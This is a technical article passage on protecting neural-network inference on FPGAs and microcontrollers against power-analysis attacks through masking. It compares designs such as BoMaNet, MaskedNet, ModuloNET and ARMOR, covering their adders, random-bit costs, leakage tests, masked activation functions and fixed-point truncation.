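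$$S = a \oplus b \oplus c, \qquad C = ab \oplus bc \oplus ca$$

The carry should be 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1, so it is the OR of their three pairwise products. XOR gives the same result because the number of products equal to 1 is never exactly two. The sum bit needs only XORs, which the circuit computes share by share. The carry needs three masked AND gates, each with its own random bit, and the circuit XORs their outputs share by share.

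Adding 1 and 1 with no incoming carry could look like this:

| | True value | Share 0 | Share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum bit $S$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $ab$, with $r = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $bc$, with $r = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $ca$, with $r = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry $C$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The result is binary 10, or 2. Every step that used both shares of the same bit also used a random bit to hide its output.

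A masked full adder takes five cycles, four of them for the AND gates. BoMaNet chains twenty of these together in a ripple-carry adder. Each position needs the carry from the position below, so one addition takes 100 cycles. In the 2020 version, the masked adder uses 954 LUTs and 1,050 flip-flops, while the ordinary adder it replaces uses 10 LUTs and no flip-flops.

The first layer also has to multiply each pixel by +1 or −1 before adding it, so a multiplexer uses the weight to select the pixel or its negative. For each of the nine bits of the result, one LUT receives the pixel's bit, the matching bit of its negative, the weight and a fresh random bit. It outputs two Boolean shares of the selected bit: the random bit, and the XOR of the random bit with the selected bit. The weight enters the LUT unmasked, as in ModuloNET. The designers assumed that a LUT switches in a single step, without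 internal glitches, but their later experiment with an AND gate that used fewer resources casts doubt on this.

### Keeping the adder busy

A running sum can't take its next product until the previous addition has finished. With 100 cycles for the adder and one for the register that stores the result, a neuron with 784 inputs would need 784 × 101 = 79,184 cycles instead of 784. (Both papers call this a 784-fold slowdown, but it is 101-fold.)

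The adder can still start a new addition every cycle, because the flip-flops between its stages keep successive additions apart. BoMaNet fills the waiting time with other neurons, whose sums don't depend on each other:

| Clock cycle | Addition that starts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuron 1, pixel 1 |
| 2 | Neuron 2, pixel 1 |
| … | … |
| 101 | Neuron 101, pixel 1 |
| 102 | Neuron 1, pixel 2 |

The first sum of neuron 1 is ready by cycle 102. The circuit works on 101 neurons at once and completes one addition per cycle, as the unprotected version does, but it has to store 101 unfinished sums. With 20 bits and two shares per sum, this takes 101 × 20 × 2 = 4,040 flip-flops, more than three times as many as in the whole unprotected circuit.

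This schedule works best when the number of neurons in a layer is a multiple of 101, which is why the hidden layers have 1,010. The output layer has only ten neurons, so the adder is idle for 91 of every 101 cycles. Over about 1,010 additions per neuron, this wastes about 92,000 cycles, which is nearly all of the roughly 3% increase from 2.85 million to 2.94 million cycles per image.

### The Kogge-Stone adder

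A faster adder would need fewer stored sums. The 2021 version uses a Kogge-Stone adder, which works out the carries in parallel. To add two numbers $u$ and $v$, it first computes two bits at each position $i$:

$$g_i = u_iv_i, \qquad p_i = u_i \oplus v_i$$

The generate bit $g_i$ is 1 if the position produces a carry by itself. The propagate bit $p_i$ is 1 if the position passes on a carry from below. The adder then merges neighbouring groups of positions, using the same two properties for each group:

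$$G = G_{\text{high}} \oplus P_{\text{high}}\,G_{\text{low}}, \qquad P = P_{\text{high}}\,P_{\text{low}}$$

The merged group generates a carry if its upper half does, or if its lower half does and the upper half propagates it. In 3 + 5, or 011 + 101 in binary, the lowest position generates a carry and the two above it propagate it, so the carry reaches the fourth position and the result is 1000, or 8.

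Each round of merging doubles the width of a group, so five rounds are enough for 20 bits. As before, the masked adder computes XORs on each share separately and replaces each AND with a Trichina gate. It takes about 30 cycles, which is consistent with six rounds of AND gates at five cycles each, one for the generate bits and five for the merging.

The circuit now needs to work on only 32 neurons at once. The paper gives the hidden layer size as 1,023 neurons in one place and 1,024 in another, but only 1,024 is a multiple of 32. Both masked versions take 2.94 million cycles, but the one with the faster adder runs a larger network, so it is slightly faster for its size. An unprotected network with 1,024 neurons per layer would already need about 2.91 million cycles, so masking with the faster adder slows it down by less than 1%.

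### What the masked network costs

| | Unprotected | Masked, ripple-carry | Masked, Kogge-Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUTs | 1,833 | 9,818 | 8,724 |
| Flip-flops | 1,125 | 7,709 | 7,483 |
| Memory blocks | 163 | 163 | 165 |
| Clock cycles per image | 2.85 million | 2.94 million | 2.94 million |

The ripple-carry version uses 5.4 times as many LUTs and 6.8 times as many flip-flops as the unprotected circuit. (The comparison with ModuloNET used the 2020 paper's totals, which differ slightly.) The faster adder lowers these ratios to 4.7 and 6.6. Dubey and colleagues care more about the LUTs because their FPGA has twice as many flip-flops as LUTs.

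Most of the extra area in the ripple-carry version is not in the adder:

| Block | Ripple-carry: LUTs | Ripple-carry: flip-flops | Kogge-Stone: LUTs | Kogge-Stone: flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers for unfinished sums | 5,486 | 4,126 | 1,792 | 1,338 |
| Random number generators | 1,188 | 1,314 | 3,112 | 2,916 |
| Masked adder | 929 | 1,135 | 1,572 | 2,074 |
| Control logic | 1,471 | 43 | 1,513 | 56 |
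| Memory for weights and biases | 1,009 | 670 | 1,027 | 677 |

The block figures don't add up exactly to the totals. The Kogge-Stone columns come from a version that also starts each layer at a random neuron, which adds only 16 LUTs and 10 flip-flops.

The buffers take up more than half of the ripple-carry version. The faster adder shrinks them to a third, which saves about 3,700 LUTs, but it contains more AND gates, which need more random bits. The adder and the random number generators together grow by about 2,600 LUTs, so the net saving is only about 1,100 LUTs, and the generators become the largest block in the design.

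These figures are hard to compare with MaskedNet's because MaskedNet does far more work per cycle. Dubey and colleagues multiplied area (LUTs plus flip-flops) by latency for each design. BoMaNet's product is about 80 times MaskedNet's, but the ratio was already 68 without protection. Masking everything therefore multiplies the area-latency product by a factor only about 18% larger than MaskedNet's partial masking does.

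### The bill for random bits

A 20-bit ripple-carry addition has 20 full adders with three masked AND gates each, and each gate needs one fresh random bit, so it needs about 60 bits. The first layer adds 784 products for each of 1,010 neurons:

$$60 \times 784 \times 1{,}010 \approx 47.5 \text{ million random bits}$$

The whole network performs about 2.84 million additions, little more than a quarter of them in the first layer, so the adder alone needs about 170 million random bits to classify one small image. The multiplexer needs another nine bits for every product in the first layer. The later comparison with ModuloNET puts BoMaNet's total at 73 random bits per cycle, or about 1.75 billion per second at 24 MHz.

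The Kogge-Stone adder needs about 158 random bits per addition, 2.6 times as many as the ripple-carry adder, because it computes 20 generate bits and merges groups 69 times, with two AND gates per merge. The LUT count of the random number generators grows by the same factor.

The random bits come from TRIVIUM, a small stream cipher that can expand an 80-bit key into as many as $2^{64}$ bits. Even if a single key supplied all 73 bits per cycle, it would last for more than 300 years of continuous running at 24 MHz. However, producing many bits in every cycle takes circuit area, and parallel hardware needs more of it because each additional masked adder needs its own random bits. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) lists the large demand for random numbers among the main drawbacks of masking.

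### Using random bits more than once

Some masked circuits can safely use a random bit in more than one place. Kumar S. V., Gierlichs and Verbauwhede (2026), in *A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Randomness Optimization in First-Order Masked Circuits*, start from the domain-oriented AND gate that ModuloNET also uses. With a fresh random bit $z$, the outputs of this gate simplify to

$$c_0 = a_0b \oplus z, \qquad c_1 = a_1b \oplus z$$

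The random bits that hid $b$ have cancelled out, so nothing after this gate depends on them through $b$, and the circuit may be able to reuse them. But it must not use the same bit to hide two signals that can reach the same gate. If one wire carries $u \oplus z$ and another carries $v \oplus z$, a glitch that combines them gives the unmasked value $u \oplus v$.

The researchers' software traces each random bit through the circuit and lists the groups of bits that a single glitch could combine. It then draws a graph with one point for each random bit and a line between any two bits in the same group. Finally, it colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Bits of the same colour can use the same physical random bit, and sharing them this way changes only the wiring of the random inputs.

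They tried this on four 32-bit adders:

| Adder | Random bits before | Random bits after | Latency in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 31 | 3 | 31 |
| Brent–Kung | 115 | 24 | 9 |
| Sklansky | 161 | 26 | 6 |
| Kogge–Stone | 259 | 27 | 5 |

The savings are large because an adder has a regular structure, in which each carry or group of positions interacts with only a few others. The same method reduced the random bits needed by a masked S-box, the nonlinear part of the AES cipher, only from 68 to 52, because the S-box's signals mix much more. AES-128 uses the S-box 200 times per encryption, including the key schedule, which takes 13,600 random bits before the optimization. BoMaNet's first layer needs about 3,500 times as many.

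Even before any reuse, the 32-bit ripple-carry adder needs only 31 random bits, about half as many as BoMaNet's 20-bit adder. It has one AND gate per carry instead of three. This is possible because the carry can also be written as

$$C = a \oplus (a \oplus b)(a \oplus c)$$

A 20-bit adder built this way would need about 20 random bits per addition. With three random bits per addition, as in the optimized adder, the first layer would need about 2.4 million bits instead of 47.5 million. The shorter latencies would also remove a buffer for every cycle saved.

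However, Kumar S. V. and colleagues designed these adders for post-quantum cryptography, and the results may not carry over to neural networks. They found no sign of leakage in 100 million simulated traces of each adder, but did not measure a chip. They also analysed each adder on its own, whereas a neuron feeds each sum back into the same adder hundreds of times. They suggest that re-randomizing each output bit might make such combinations safe, but leave this for future work. For a 20-bit ripple-carry adder, re-randomizing would raise the number of random bits per addition from 3 to 23. The first layer would then need about 18 million random bits, still less than half of what BoMaNet uses.

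### First-order tests of the masked network

Dubey and colleagues ran the leakage test on BoMaNet's complete inference with two million traces. The t-scores exceeded the limit of 4.5 throughout when the random number generators were off, but only at the beginning when they were on. MaskedNet's balanced sign bit had leaked after about 40,000 traces.

They attribute the remaining leak at the beginning of the inference to the raw pixels, and they later built a special version of ModuloNET to avoid this effect. The explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because the multiplexer combines the pixels with the secret weights during the same part of the inference. If a glitch in one of its LUTs exposed a product of a pixel and a weight, the t-scores would exceed the limit there too. The test is therefore least informative about the first layer, which is the easiest to attack.

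The test of the complete inference also recorded only about five samples per clock cycle, which could miss a short glitch. The researchers therefore tested the AND gate separately at 333 samples per cycle, with 32 copies running in parallel to strengthen the signal. They found no first-order leakage in 500,000 traces, but a second-order test on the same gates did find second-order leakage (described in a later section). They also used the higher sampling rate for the Kogge-Stone version, but tested only the transition from the input layer to the next layer and the whole output layer, and found leakage only in the input layer.

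### A cheaper AND gate that leaks

Trichina's gate has five inputs: two shares of each bit and the random bit. A single LUT on this FPGA can therefore compute the whole masked output at once, without the chain of XOR gates and flip-flops. This makes the adder faster, so the circuit also needs fewer buffers. Dubey and colleagues report that the complete design shrinks by a factor of 2.7 in LUTs and 3 in flip-flops. Measured against the ripple-carry version, this would leave a masked network with only about twice the LUTs of the unprotected one. (Their introduction gives the saving in area times latency as only a factor of two, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.)

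However, the gate leaks. In a test of a masked full adder built this way, the t-scores passed the limit after about 270,000 traces. A LUT is a small circuit that selects one stored bit according to its inputs. If the inputs arrive at slightly different times, the LUT can briefly select the wrong bits, and these glitches can expose the unmasked value inside it. Flip-flops outside the LUT can't prevent this. BoMaNet's multiplexer also relies on the assumption that LUTs don't leak this way, although it has fewer inputs and may leak less.

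Dubey and colleagues argue that designers might accept such a gate anyway. As in ModuloNET, they compare power analysis with the purely mathematical attack, which they say typically takes around $2^{20}$ queries (about a million) on a small network. Protection against power analysis that lasts a few million traces would then be enough. A cipher needs much more because it has no such shortcut.

The single-LUT gate doesn't meet this standard, since 270,000 traces is about a quarter of $2^{20}$. Recovering the weights could take many more traces than detecting the leak, but the researchers did not attempt the attack, so the number needed is unknown. Recording two million traces of the full inference took them a week, so 270,000 would take about a day.

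## Masking activation functions and the choice of output class

The activation function and the choice of the class with the highest score are not linear, unlike a weighted sum, so a device can't compute them on each share separately. In a BNN, both steps require the device to find out whether a number is negative while holding it only as two shares.

MaskedNet performs this step only 3,072 times per image, compared with about 2.9 million additions, but the step takes so much circuitry that it accounts for most of the design's extra LUTs.

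### Why the carry needs a mask

Let the two shares of a sum be $u$ and $v$, each 19 bits wide as in MaskedNet, with bits numbered from 0 to 18. The sign of $u+v$ is its top bit:

$$s = u_{18} \oplus v_{18} \oplus c_{18}$$

Here $c_{18}$ is the carry that arrives from the lower bits. The device could keep $u_{18}$ and $v_{18}$ apart as two Boolean shares, so only the carry is difficult. Each carry depends on the one below it:

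$$c_{i+1} = u_iv_i \oplus c_i(u_i \oplus v_i)$$

This formula multiplies a bit of one share by a bit of the other, and the product depends on the secret even at the lowest position. The first carry is $u_0v_0$, and the lowest bit of the true sum is $u_0 \oplus v_0$. If that bit is 1, exactly one of $u_0$ and $v_0$ is 1, so the carry is always 0. If it is 0, the two bits are equal and the carry is 1 half the time. An attacker who measures the power used to compute an unmasked carry over many traces can therefore tell the two cases apart.

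### MaskedNet's chain of 19 tables

MaskedNet computes the carries one after another and masks each one with a fresh random bit. Its abstract mentions masked ReLU units, but the circuit computes the sign function of a binarized neural network (BNN).

The chain consists of 19 small lookup tables. The first takes the lowest bit of each share and a random bit $r_0$, and outputs $r_0$ and the carry XORed with $r_0$. Every later table has five inputs: the next bit of each share, the masked carry from the previous table, the random bit that masks it, and a new random bit. It computes the new carry and masks it with the new random bit. The last table produces the sign instead of a carry.

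With 4-bit numbers, a sum of −2 might consist of the shares 5 and −7, which are 0101 and 1001 in binary:

| Position | Bit of 5 | Bit of −7 | True output | Random bit | Masked output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 1 | 1 | carry 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | carry 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | carry 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (top) | 0 | 1 | sign 1 | 0 | 1 |

The tables output only the values in the last two columns. XORing the last pair gives 1, so the sum is negative and the neuron's output is −1.

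The chain takes 19 clock cycles, but flip-flops between the tables let a new sum enter every cycle, so the circuit still produces one activation per cycle. Each table uses one random bit, so the activations of the three hidden layers use 3 × 1,024 × 19 = 58,368 random bits per image, far fewer than the 170 million that BoMaNet's adder needs.

The weak point is inside each table, where the masked carry and its mask are combined. Dubey and colleagues fitted each output into a single LUT and stored it in a flip-flop to limit glitches. Their later single-LUT AND gate leaked after about 270,000 traces, which casts doubt on this approach. MaskedNet's tables have the same number of inputs as that gate, and the first-order attacks on them stopped at 100,000 traces, so a leak of similar size could have gone unnoticed.

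### Converting the result for the next layer

The chain outputs each activation as two Boolean shares, but the next layer's adder tree needs arithmetic shares. MaskedNet combines converting between them with multiplying by the weights.

If the bits 1 and 0 stand for +1 and −1, multiplying by a weight of +1 keeps the bit and multiplying by −1 flips it. Flipping one Boolean share flips the value, so the circuit applies the weight to only one share. For example, if an activation of +1 has the shares 0 and 1 and its weight is −1, flipping the first share gives 1 and 1, which XOR to 0, or −1.

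The adder tree accepts only 784 inputs, but a hidden layer has 1,024 activations, so the circuit uses 512 masked tables that each handle two activations. A table takes the four shares and a 2-bit random number $R$ between −2 and 1, and outputs $R$ and the sum of the two products minus $R$. For example, if the products are −1 and +1 and $R$ is −2, the outputs are −2 and 2, which add up to 0. (The paper gives five inputs per table, but four shares and a 2-bit number make six.) The sign of the second output leaks information, and MaskedNet hides this leak with balanced logic.

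Dubey and colleagues list the conversion among the four operations they attacked, but they report results only for the adder tree, the activation function and the output layer, so the evidence for the conversion is weaker.

Larger numbers need a more general method. *Efficient Boolean-to-Arithmetic Mask Conversion in Hardware* credits Goubin with a first-order method from 2001 that takes the same number of steps for any word length. Suppose the device holds $x$ as $x' = x \oplus r$ and $r$, and needs $A = x - r$. Computing $(x' \oplus r) - r$ directly would expose $x$. Goubin's method draws another random number $g$ and uses the identity

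$$A = \big[(x' \oplus g) - g\big] \oplus \big[(x' \oplus g \oplus r) - (g \oplus r)\big] \oplus x'$$

For example, with 4-bit numbers $x = 6$, $r = 5$, $x' = 3$ and $g = 12$, the first bracket is 15 − 12 = 3, the second is 10 − 9 = 1, and 3 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 3 = 1. The new shares are 1 and 5, which add up to 6. If the device computes $g \oplus r$ before combining it with $x'$, no step produces $x$.

Converting arithmetic shares to Boolean shares takes longer for longer words because of the carry chain. MaskedNet's sign function computes this carry chain but keeps only the top bit of the result.

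### Why the sign costs BoMaNet almost nothing

Because BoMaNet uses Boolean shares for its sums, its masked adder outputs the top bit already split into two shares. The activation is +1 when this bit is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so the circuit only has to invert the bit. Dubey and colleagues describe a masked version that inverts one share and leaves the other unchanged, which needs no AND gate or random bit.

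The cost of handling carries has moved from the activation function to the additions:

| | Each addition in a weighted sum | Sign of the sum | Conversion for the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | Two ordinary additions | 19 masked tables | 512 masked tables |
| BoMaNet | A masked 20-bit adder | One inverter | None |
| ModuloNET | Two ordinary additions modulo $2^{15}$ | A masked carry tree | One bit to 15-bit shares |

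A hidden neuron performs about a thousand additions and computes the sign of the sum once. Masking the carries once per neuron therefore takes less computation than masking them in every addition, as long as the arithmetic shares don't leak.

### Comparing two output scores

To find the winning class, the circuit has to compare ten scores that it holds only as shares.

MaskedNet turns the comparison into another sign problem. Let the scores be $a = a_1 + a_2$ and $b = b_1 + b_2$. Moving terms from one side to the other gives

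$$a_1 + a_2 \ge b_1 + b_2 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad (a_1 - b_2) + (a_2 - b_1) \ge 0$$

To compare scores $a$ and $b$, the circuit finds the sign of $a - b = (a_1 - b_2) + (a_2 - b_1)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of $a$, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the shares of $b$. Each bracket contains one share of each score, so the circuit can compute it without combining the two shares of either score. Suppose $a = 40$ has the shares 100 and −60, and $b = 35$ has the shares −20 and 55. The first bracket is 100 − 55 = 45 and the second is −60 + 20 = −40. The masked carry chain then finds the sign of 45 + (−40) without adding them. The sign is positive, since the sum would be 5, so $a$ is larger. The circuit reuses the chain that computes the activations, so the output layer needs little new hardware.

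BoMaNet keeps a running maximum and subtracts each new score from it. Subtracting a number in binary means inverting all its bits, adding the result and adding 1. Inverting a masked number only requires inverting one share, and the extra 1 enters the adder as the initial carry, so the existing masked adder can also subtract.

If the current maximum is 40 and the new score is 45, the difference is −5 and its top bit is 1, so the new score must replace the old one. The circuit can't simply branch on this bit, because the bit is secret and exists only as two shares. It passes both scores through a masked multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of two values according to a control bit. If $s$ is the top bit, a multiplexer can compute each bit of the result as

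$$\text{max}_{\text{new}} = \text{max}_{\text{old}} \oplus s\,(\text{max}_{\text{old}} \oplus \text{score})$$

This gives the old maximum when $s$ is 0 and the new score when $s$ is 1. In this form, it takes one masked AND gate per bit, or 20 for a 20-bit score. Each comparison has to wait for the previous one, but ten comparisons with the ripple-carry adder take only about 1,000 of the 2.94 million cycles per image.

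### Why the index of the winner is secret too

The device also has to store which class the current maximum belongs to. BoMaNet holds this index as Boolean shares and updates it with a second masked multiplexer, even though the attacker will see the final class.

The index of the highest score also needs masking because it changes during the search. Suppose the scores for the digits 0 to 9 are 12, 5, −3, 40, 8, 1, 22, 45, 0 and −7. An unmasked index register would hold 0, then 3, then 7. Someone who could tell from the power consumption when the register changed would learn that digit 3 scored higher than digit 0, that digit 7 scored higher than digit 3, and that no other digit beat the highest score before it. The masked subtraction is meant to hide these comparison results, and the user of the device learns only that digit 7 won.

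Dubey and colleagues compare the threat to a known-ciphertext attack on a cipher, in which the attacker starts from the output and works backwards. BoMaNet therefore outputs the class as two shares, which the device needs to combine only when it uses the answer.

Masking does not prevent an attacker from using the power trace to time a voltage disturbance that makes the chip choose the wrong class. *Shuffled-ArgMax* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this threat by shuffling, which a later section covers.

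### ARMOR's lookup tables for software

The circuits above run on FPGAs. Software on an ordinary processor does the same work with instructions that handle whole words, so following a carry from bit to bit is slow. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed in *ARMOR* that the activation function and the choice of the highest score (argmax) both depend on extracting a sign bit, and they used lookup tables to extract it.

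The standard masked table lookup shows why this helps. Suppose a device works modulo 16 and holds −2, which wraps around to 14, as the random number 11 and the share 3. Before it handles the share, it draws a random bit $t$ and fills a 16-entry table. Entry $j$ contains the top bit of $j + 11$ modulo 16, XORed with $t$. The device then reads entry 3. Since 3 + 11 = 14, or 1110 in binary, the top bit is 1, and if $t$ is 1 the entry contains 0. The entry and $t$ are two Boolean shares of the sign. The device fills in every entry regardless of the secret, and the address it reads is random.

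A table for a 16-bit sum would need 65,536 entries, too many for a small microcontroller to rebuild for each new mask. Software can instead process a few bits at a time and pass a masked carry from one table to the next. MaskedNet uses a similar chain but handles one bit per step, so processing four bits per table would cut 16 steps to four.

Shin and colleagues also found and removed some earlier masking gadgets that were faulty and reduced the network's accuracy. A gadget can hide its secrets and still compute the wrong answer. For example, suppose a gadget saves time by using only the upper four bits of two 8-bit shares. The number 3 could have the shares 127 and 132, because 127 + 132 = 259 = 256 + 3. Their upper halves are 7 and 8, which add up to 15, or 1111 in binary, so the gadget gives a negative sign. The lower halves, 15 and 4, would have produced a carry that turned 15 into 16,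 which wraps to 0 and gives the right sign. Such errors mostly affect totals close to zero. In a BNN, each one flips an activation between +1 and −1, since there are no values in between.

The code published with *ARMOR* runs a BNN with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 neurons and ten outputs on the MNIST digits. Its expected results for 10,000 images include a loss of 0 in both the hidden and output layers, which means that masking changed none of the values. The network mislabels 1,097 of the images, an accuracy of about 89%. This is low for MNIST because the network is small, not because it is masked.

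Shin and colleagues report a 42% performance improvement over the best earlier software masking, from *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022). The next section describes the gadgets in that paper. The 42% could mean that the new version uses 42% fewer clock cycles, making it about 1.7 times as fast, or that it runs at 1.42 times the speed, saving about 30% of the cycles. The published code counts cycles on an x86-64 processor, the type in most desktop computers, so the gain on a microcontroller could be different.

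There is less evidence on leakage than on speed and accuracy. *ARMOR* claims first-order masking, but the published code only measures cycles and compares outputs, neither of which can reveal a leak. Masked software that is secure in theory can still leak on a real chip. If a processor holds 15 as the Boolean shares 9 and 6 and loads the second share into the register that held the first, the Hamming distance between them is 4, which is the Hamming weight of 15. The power consumption at that moment then depends on the secret, although neither share does on its own. Ruling this out requires power traces from the target device.

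Table lookups can also leak through timing. A processor with a cache reads recently used entries faster than others, while a simple microcontroller without one usually takes the same time for each. Activation functions have timing leaks even without masking. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, and a later section covers these timing leaks.

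### What ReLU needs beyond the sign

All the networks so far output only a sign. ReLU also has to return the number itself when it isn't negative. If $d$ is 1 for a nonnegative $x$ and 0 for a negative one, then

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = d \cdot x$$

ReLU multiplies $x$ by its inverted sign bit, and the masked device holds both as shares. With Boolean shares, it needs one masked AND gate for every bit of $x$, so a 20-bit ReLU needs 20 gates. If they are Trichina gates, each also needs its own random bit. BoMaNet's sign function, by contrast, needs only an inverter.

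With arithmetic shares, the device first converts $d$ into arithmetic shares $d_0 + d_1$ and then multiplies. As with the masked AND gate, the product has four parts, and a fresh random number $z$ has to hide the partial results:

$$y_0 = d_0x_0 + (d_0x_1 + z), \qquad y_1 = d_1x_1 + (d_1x_0 - z)$$

Take $x = 5$ modulo 16, with the shares 12 and 9. Since 5 is nonnegative, $d$ is 1, which could have the shares 7 and 10. With $z = 4$, the formulas give $y_0 = 7$ and $y_1 = 14$, which add up to 21, or 5 modulo 16. For a negative $x$, $d$ would be 0 and the two outputs would add up to 0 modulo 16, but each output would still look random on its own.

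The same extra step appears in secure multi-party computation, where several computers calculate on shares so that none of them sees the data. *CBNN (2024)* describes a three-party system that uses ReLU alongside the sign function because purely binary networks lose accuracy. The parties get the sign almost directly from shares of the top bit, but ReLU also requires oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets one party receive one of several values without revealing which. The system protects data from the other parties, not from power measurements.

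### Softmax and other functions with exponentials

Softmax turns scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier that reports only the winning class can leave softmax out, because the class with the highest score always has the highest probability. A device that reports probabilities has to compute softmax, as does a network that uses it in its inner layers.

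Masking softmax requires more than finding the sign of a value. If $z = z_0 + z_1$, then $e^z = e^{z_0} \cdot e^{z_1}$, so the device can apply the exponential to each share separately, but the results are multiplicative shares, whose product is $e^z$. The denominator is a sum over classes, which requires additive shares. The device would therefore need a masked conversion from multiplicative to additive shares for every class, followed by a masked division.

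The nearest published design appears to be a Korea University patent, *Method for implementing activation function using masking technique* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026). It replaces activation functions that contain an exponential with a table of precomputed values, with more entries where the function is steep. The device splits the input into a random number and the remainder, rounds each part to an entry number, and reads the table at the sum of the two entry numbers.

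In this basic form, the sum points to the entry for the unmasked input, so the address would leak it. One claim deals with this by shifting the table by a masking constant and adding the same constant to the address. Another splits each stored value into two shares, so the output also consists of shares. Rounding the input shares separately can move the result by one entry. In a table with steps of 0.5, an input of 1.1 belongs to the entry for 1.0, but its shares 0.3 and 0.8 round to 0.5 and 1.0, so they lead to the entry for 1.5. The claims describe functions of a single input, such as one exponential, and leave open how to mask the sum and division in softmax.

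## Masking networks with multi-bit weights

Many networks on small devices store their weights as 8-bit integers or as fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. The device has to multiply inputs by these weights, whereas a BNN only copies or negates its inputs, so the results are larger. The product of an 8-bit pixel and an 8-bit weight takes 16 bits. A sum of 784 such products can reach 784 × 255 × 128, or about 25.6 million, which takes 26 bits with the sign, compared with the 15 bits ModuloNET needed.

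Masking adds to this because the shares of a small number are not small. A pixel of 200 fits in 8 bits, but if the sums are modulo $2^{26}$, each of its arithmetic shares is a random 26-bit number. The circuit therefore multiplies 26-bit numbers by 8-bit weights, once for each share. Masking the weights as well, which ModuloNET doesn't do, doubles the number of multiplications again:

$$(x_0 + x_1)(w_0 + w_1) = x_0w_0 + x_0w_1 + x_1w_0 + x_1w_1$$

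### Why dropping the low bits can go wrong

With six fractional bits, a device stores each value multiplied by 64, so 1.5 becomes 96 and 0.75 becomes 48. The product, 96 × 48 = 4,608, has twelve fractional bits. To return to six, the device divides by 64 and rounds down, which gives 72, or 1.125. Without this step, called truncation, the numbers would grow by six bits in every layer.

Truncating each share separately gives the wrong result. Suppose the device works modulo 65,536 and holds 4,608 as the shares 20,144 and 50,000, which add up to 70,144 = 65,536 + 4,608. Dividing both shares by 64 and rounding down gives 314 and 781, which add up to 1,095 instead of 72. The division turns the extra 65,536 into 1,024, which reduction modulo 65,536 no longer removes.

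Athanasiou and colleagues solved most of this problem with a method from secure multi-party computation. The device treats the second share as a negative number, so 50,000 becomes 50,000 − 65,536 = −15,536. Truncating both shares then gives 314 − 242 = 72. Each share is rounded separately, so the result can be off by one in the last place, which is 1/64 here.

The method fails completely when the second share happens to be small:

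| First share | Second share | Second share as a negative number | After truncation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,144 | 50,000 | −15,536 | 314 − 242 = 72 | 1.125 |
| 1,608 | 3,000 | −62,536 | 25 − 977 = −952 | −14.875 |

In the second row, the shares add up to 4,608 without wrapping around, so subtracting 65,536 introduces an error. This happens whenever the second share is 4,608 or less, which is true for about 7% of random choices.

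Each additional bit in the word halves the maximum chance of failure, which is $2^{t+1-\ell}$ for values smaller than $2^t$ in size and words of $\ell$ bits. Athanasiou and colleagues chose $\ell = 32$ and $t = 16$, for a failure rate of at most one in about 33,000. (Their text gives 99.99% as the chance of a wrong result, but by the formula, it is the chance of a correct one.) However, the limit of $2^{16}$ applies before truncation, when it corresponds to a value of only 16. A neuron whose total is 100 would fail about once in 10,500 times, and each failure would shift the result by about a million.

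On nine networks that classify MNIST digits, masking changed the accuracy by between −0.33 and +0.19 percentage points. Athanasiou and colleagues found no trend across architectures. However, judging by layer sizes, the network with the largest loss also truncates most often, about 19,000 times per image, compared with 266 times for a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons.

Boolean shares don't have this problem. XOR treats each bit position separately, so shifting both shares to the right shifts the value exactly. But Boolean shares require masked adders, as in BoMaNet.

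### Software gadgets that work together

Athanasiou and colleagues wrote a C library of masked gadgets for fixed-point networks. The device stores the weights as shares and gives them new masks before each inference, so it never has to recombine them.

The main gadget computes a weighted sum. It draws one random number $r$, sets two running totals to $-r$ and $r$, and then updates both for each input:

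$$c_0 \leftarrow c_0 + x_0w_1 + x_1w_0, \qquad c_1 \leftarrow c_1 + x_0w_0 + x_1w_1$$

For example, modulo 16, an input of 3 could have the shares 12 and 7, and a weight of 5 the shares 9 and 12. With $r = 6$, the totals become 9 and 6, which add up to 15.

Without $r$, the second total would leak. If the input and the weight are both 0, the two shares of each are negatives of each other, so $x_0w_0 + x_1w_1 = 2x_0w_0$, which is always even. If the input is 1 and the weight is 0, the sum is odd half the time. A single $r$ protects the whole weighted sum because every running total contains it.

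The gadgets must also be secure when combined. Cryptographers usually analyse masking in the probing model, which assumes an attacker who can read any $t$ intermediate values. A gadget with $t+1$ shares is secure if a simulator that knows at most $t$ shares of each input could produce readings with the same distribution. Those shares are random and independent of the secret, so the readings reveal nothing about it.

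Two gadgets that are each secure in this sense can leak when the device connects them. Suppose one gadget doubles $x$ by doubling both shares, and the next multiplies the result by $x$. The multiplication computes $2x_0 \cdot x_1$. If $x$ is odd, exactly one of its shares is odd, so this product is a multiple of 4. If $x$ is even, both shares are odd half the time, and then the product is not a multiple of 4. One probe therefore leaks information about whether $x$ is odd. Neural networks contain this pattern, since ReLU computes a sign bit from $x$ and then multiplies it by $x$.

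Athanasiou and colleagues therefore proved a stricter property, called strong non-interference. A simulator must be able to reproduce any $t$ readings using no more shares of each input than the number of readings inside the gadget, not counting readings of its output shares. With one probe, the simulator must therefore reproduce a reading of an output share without any input share. In the example, the doubling gadget could achieve this by subtracting a fresh random number from one output share and adding it to the other. Gadgets with this property remain secure in any combination, so the proof covers complete networks of any size.

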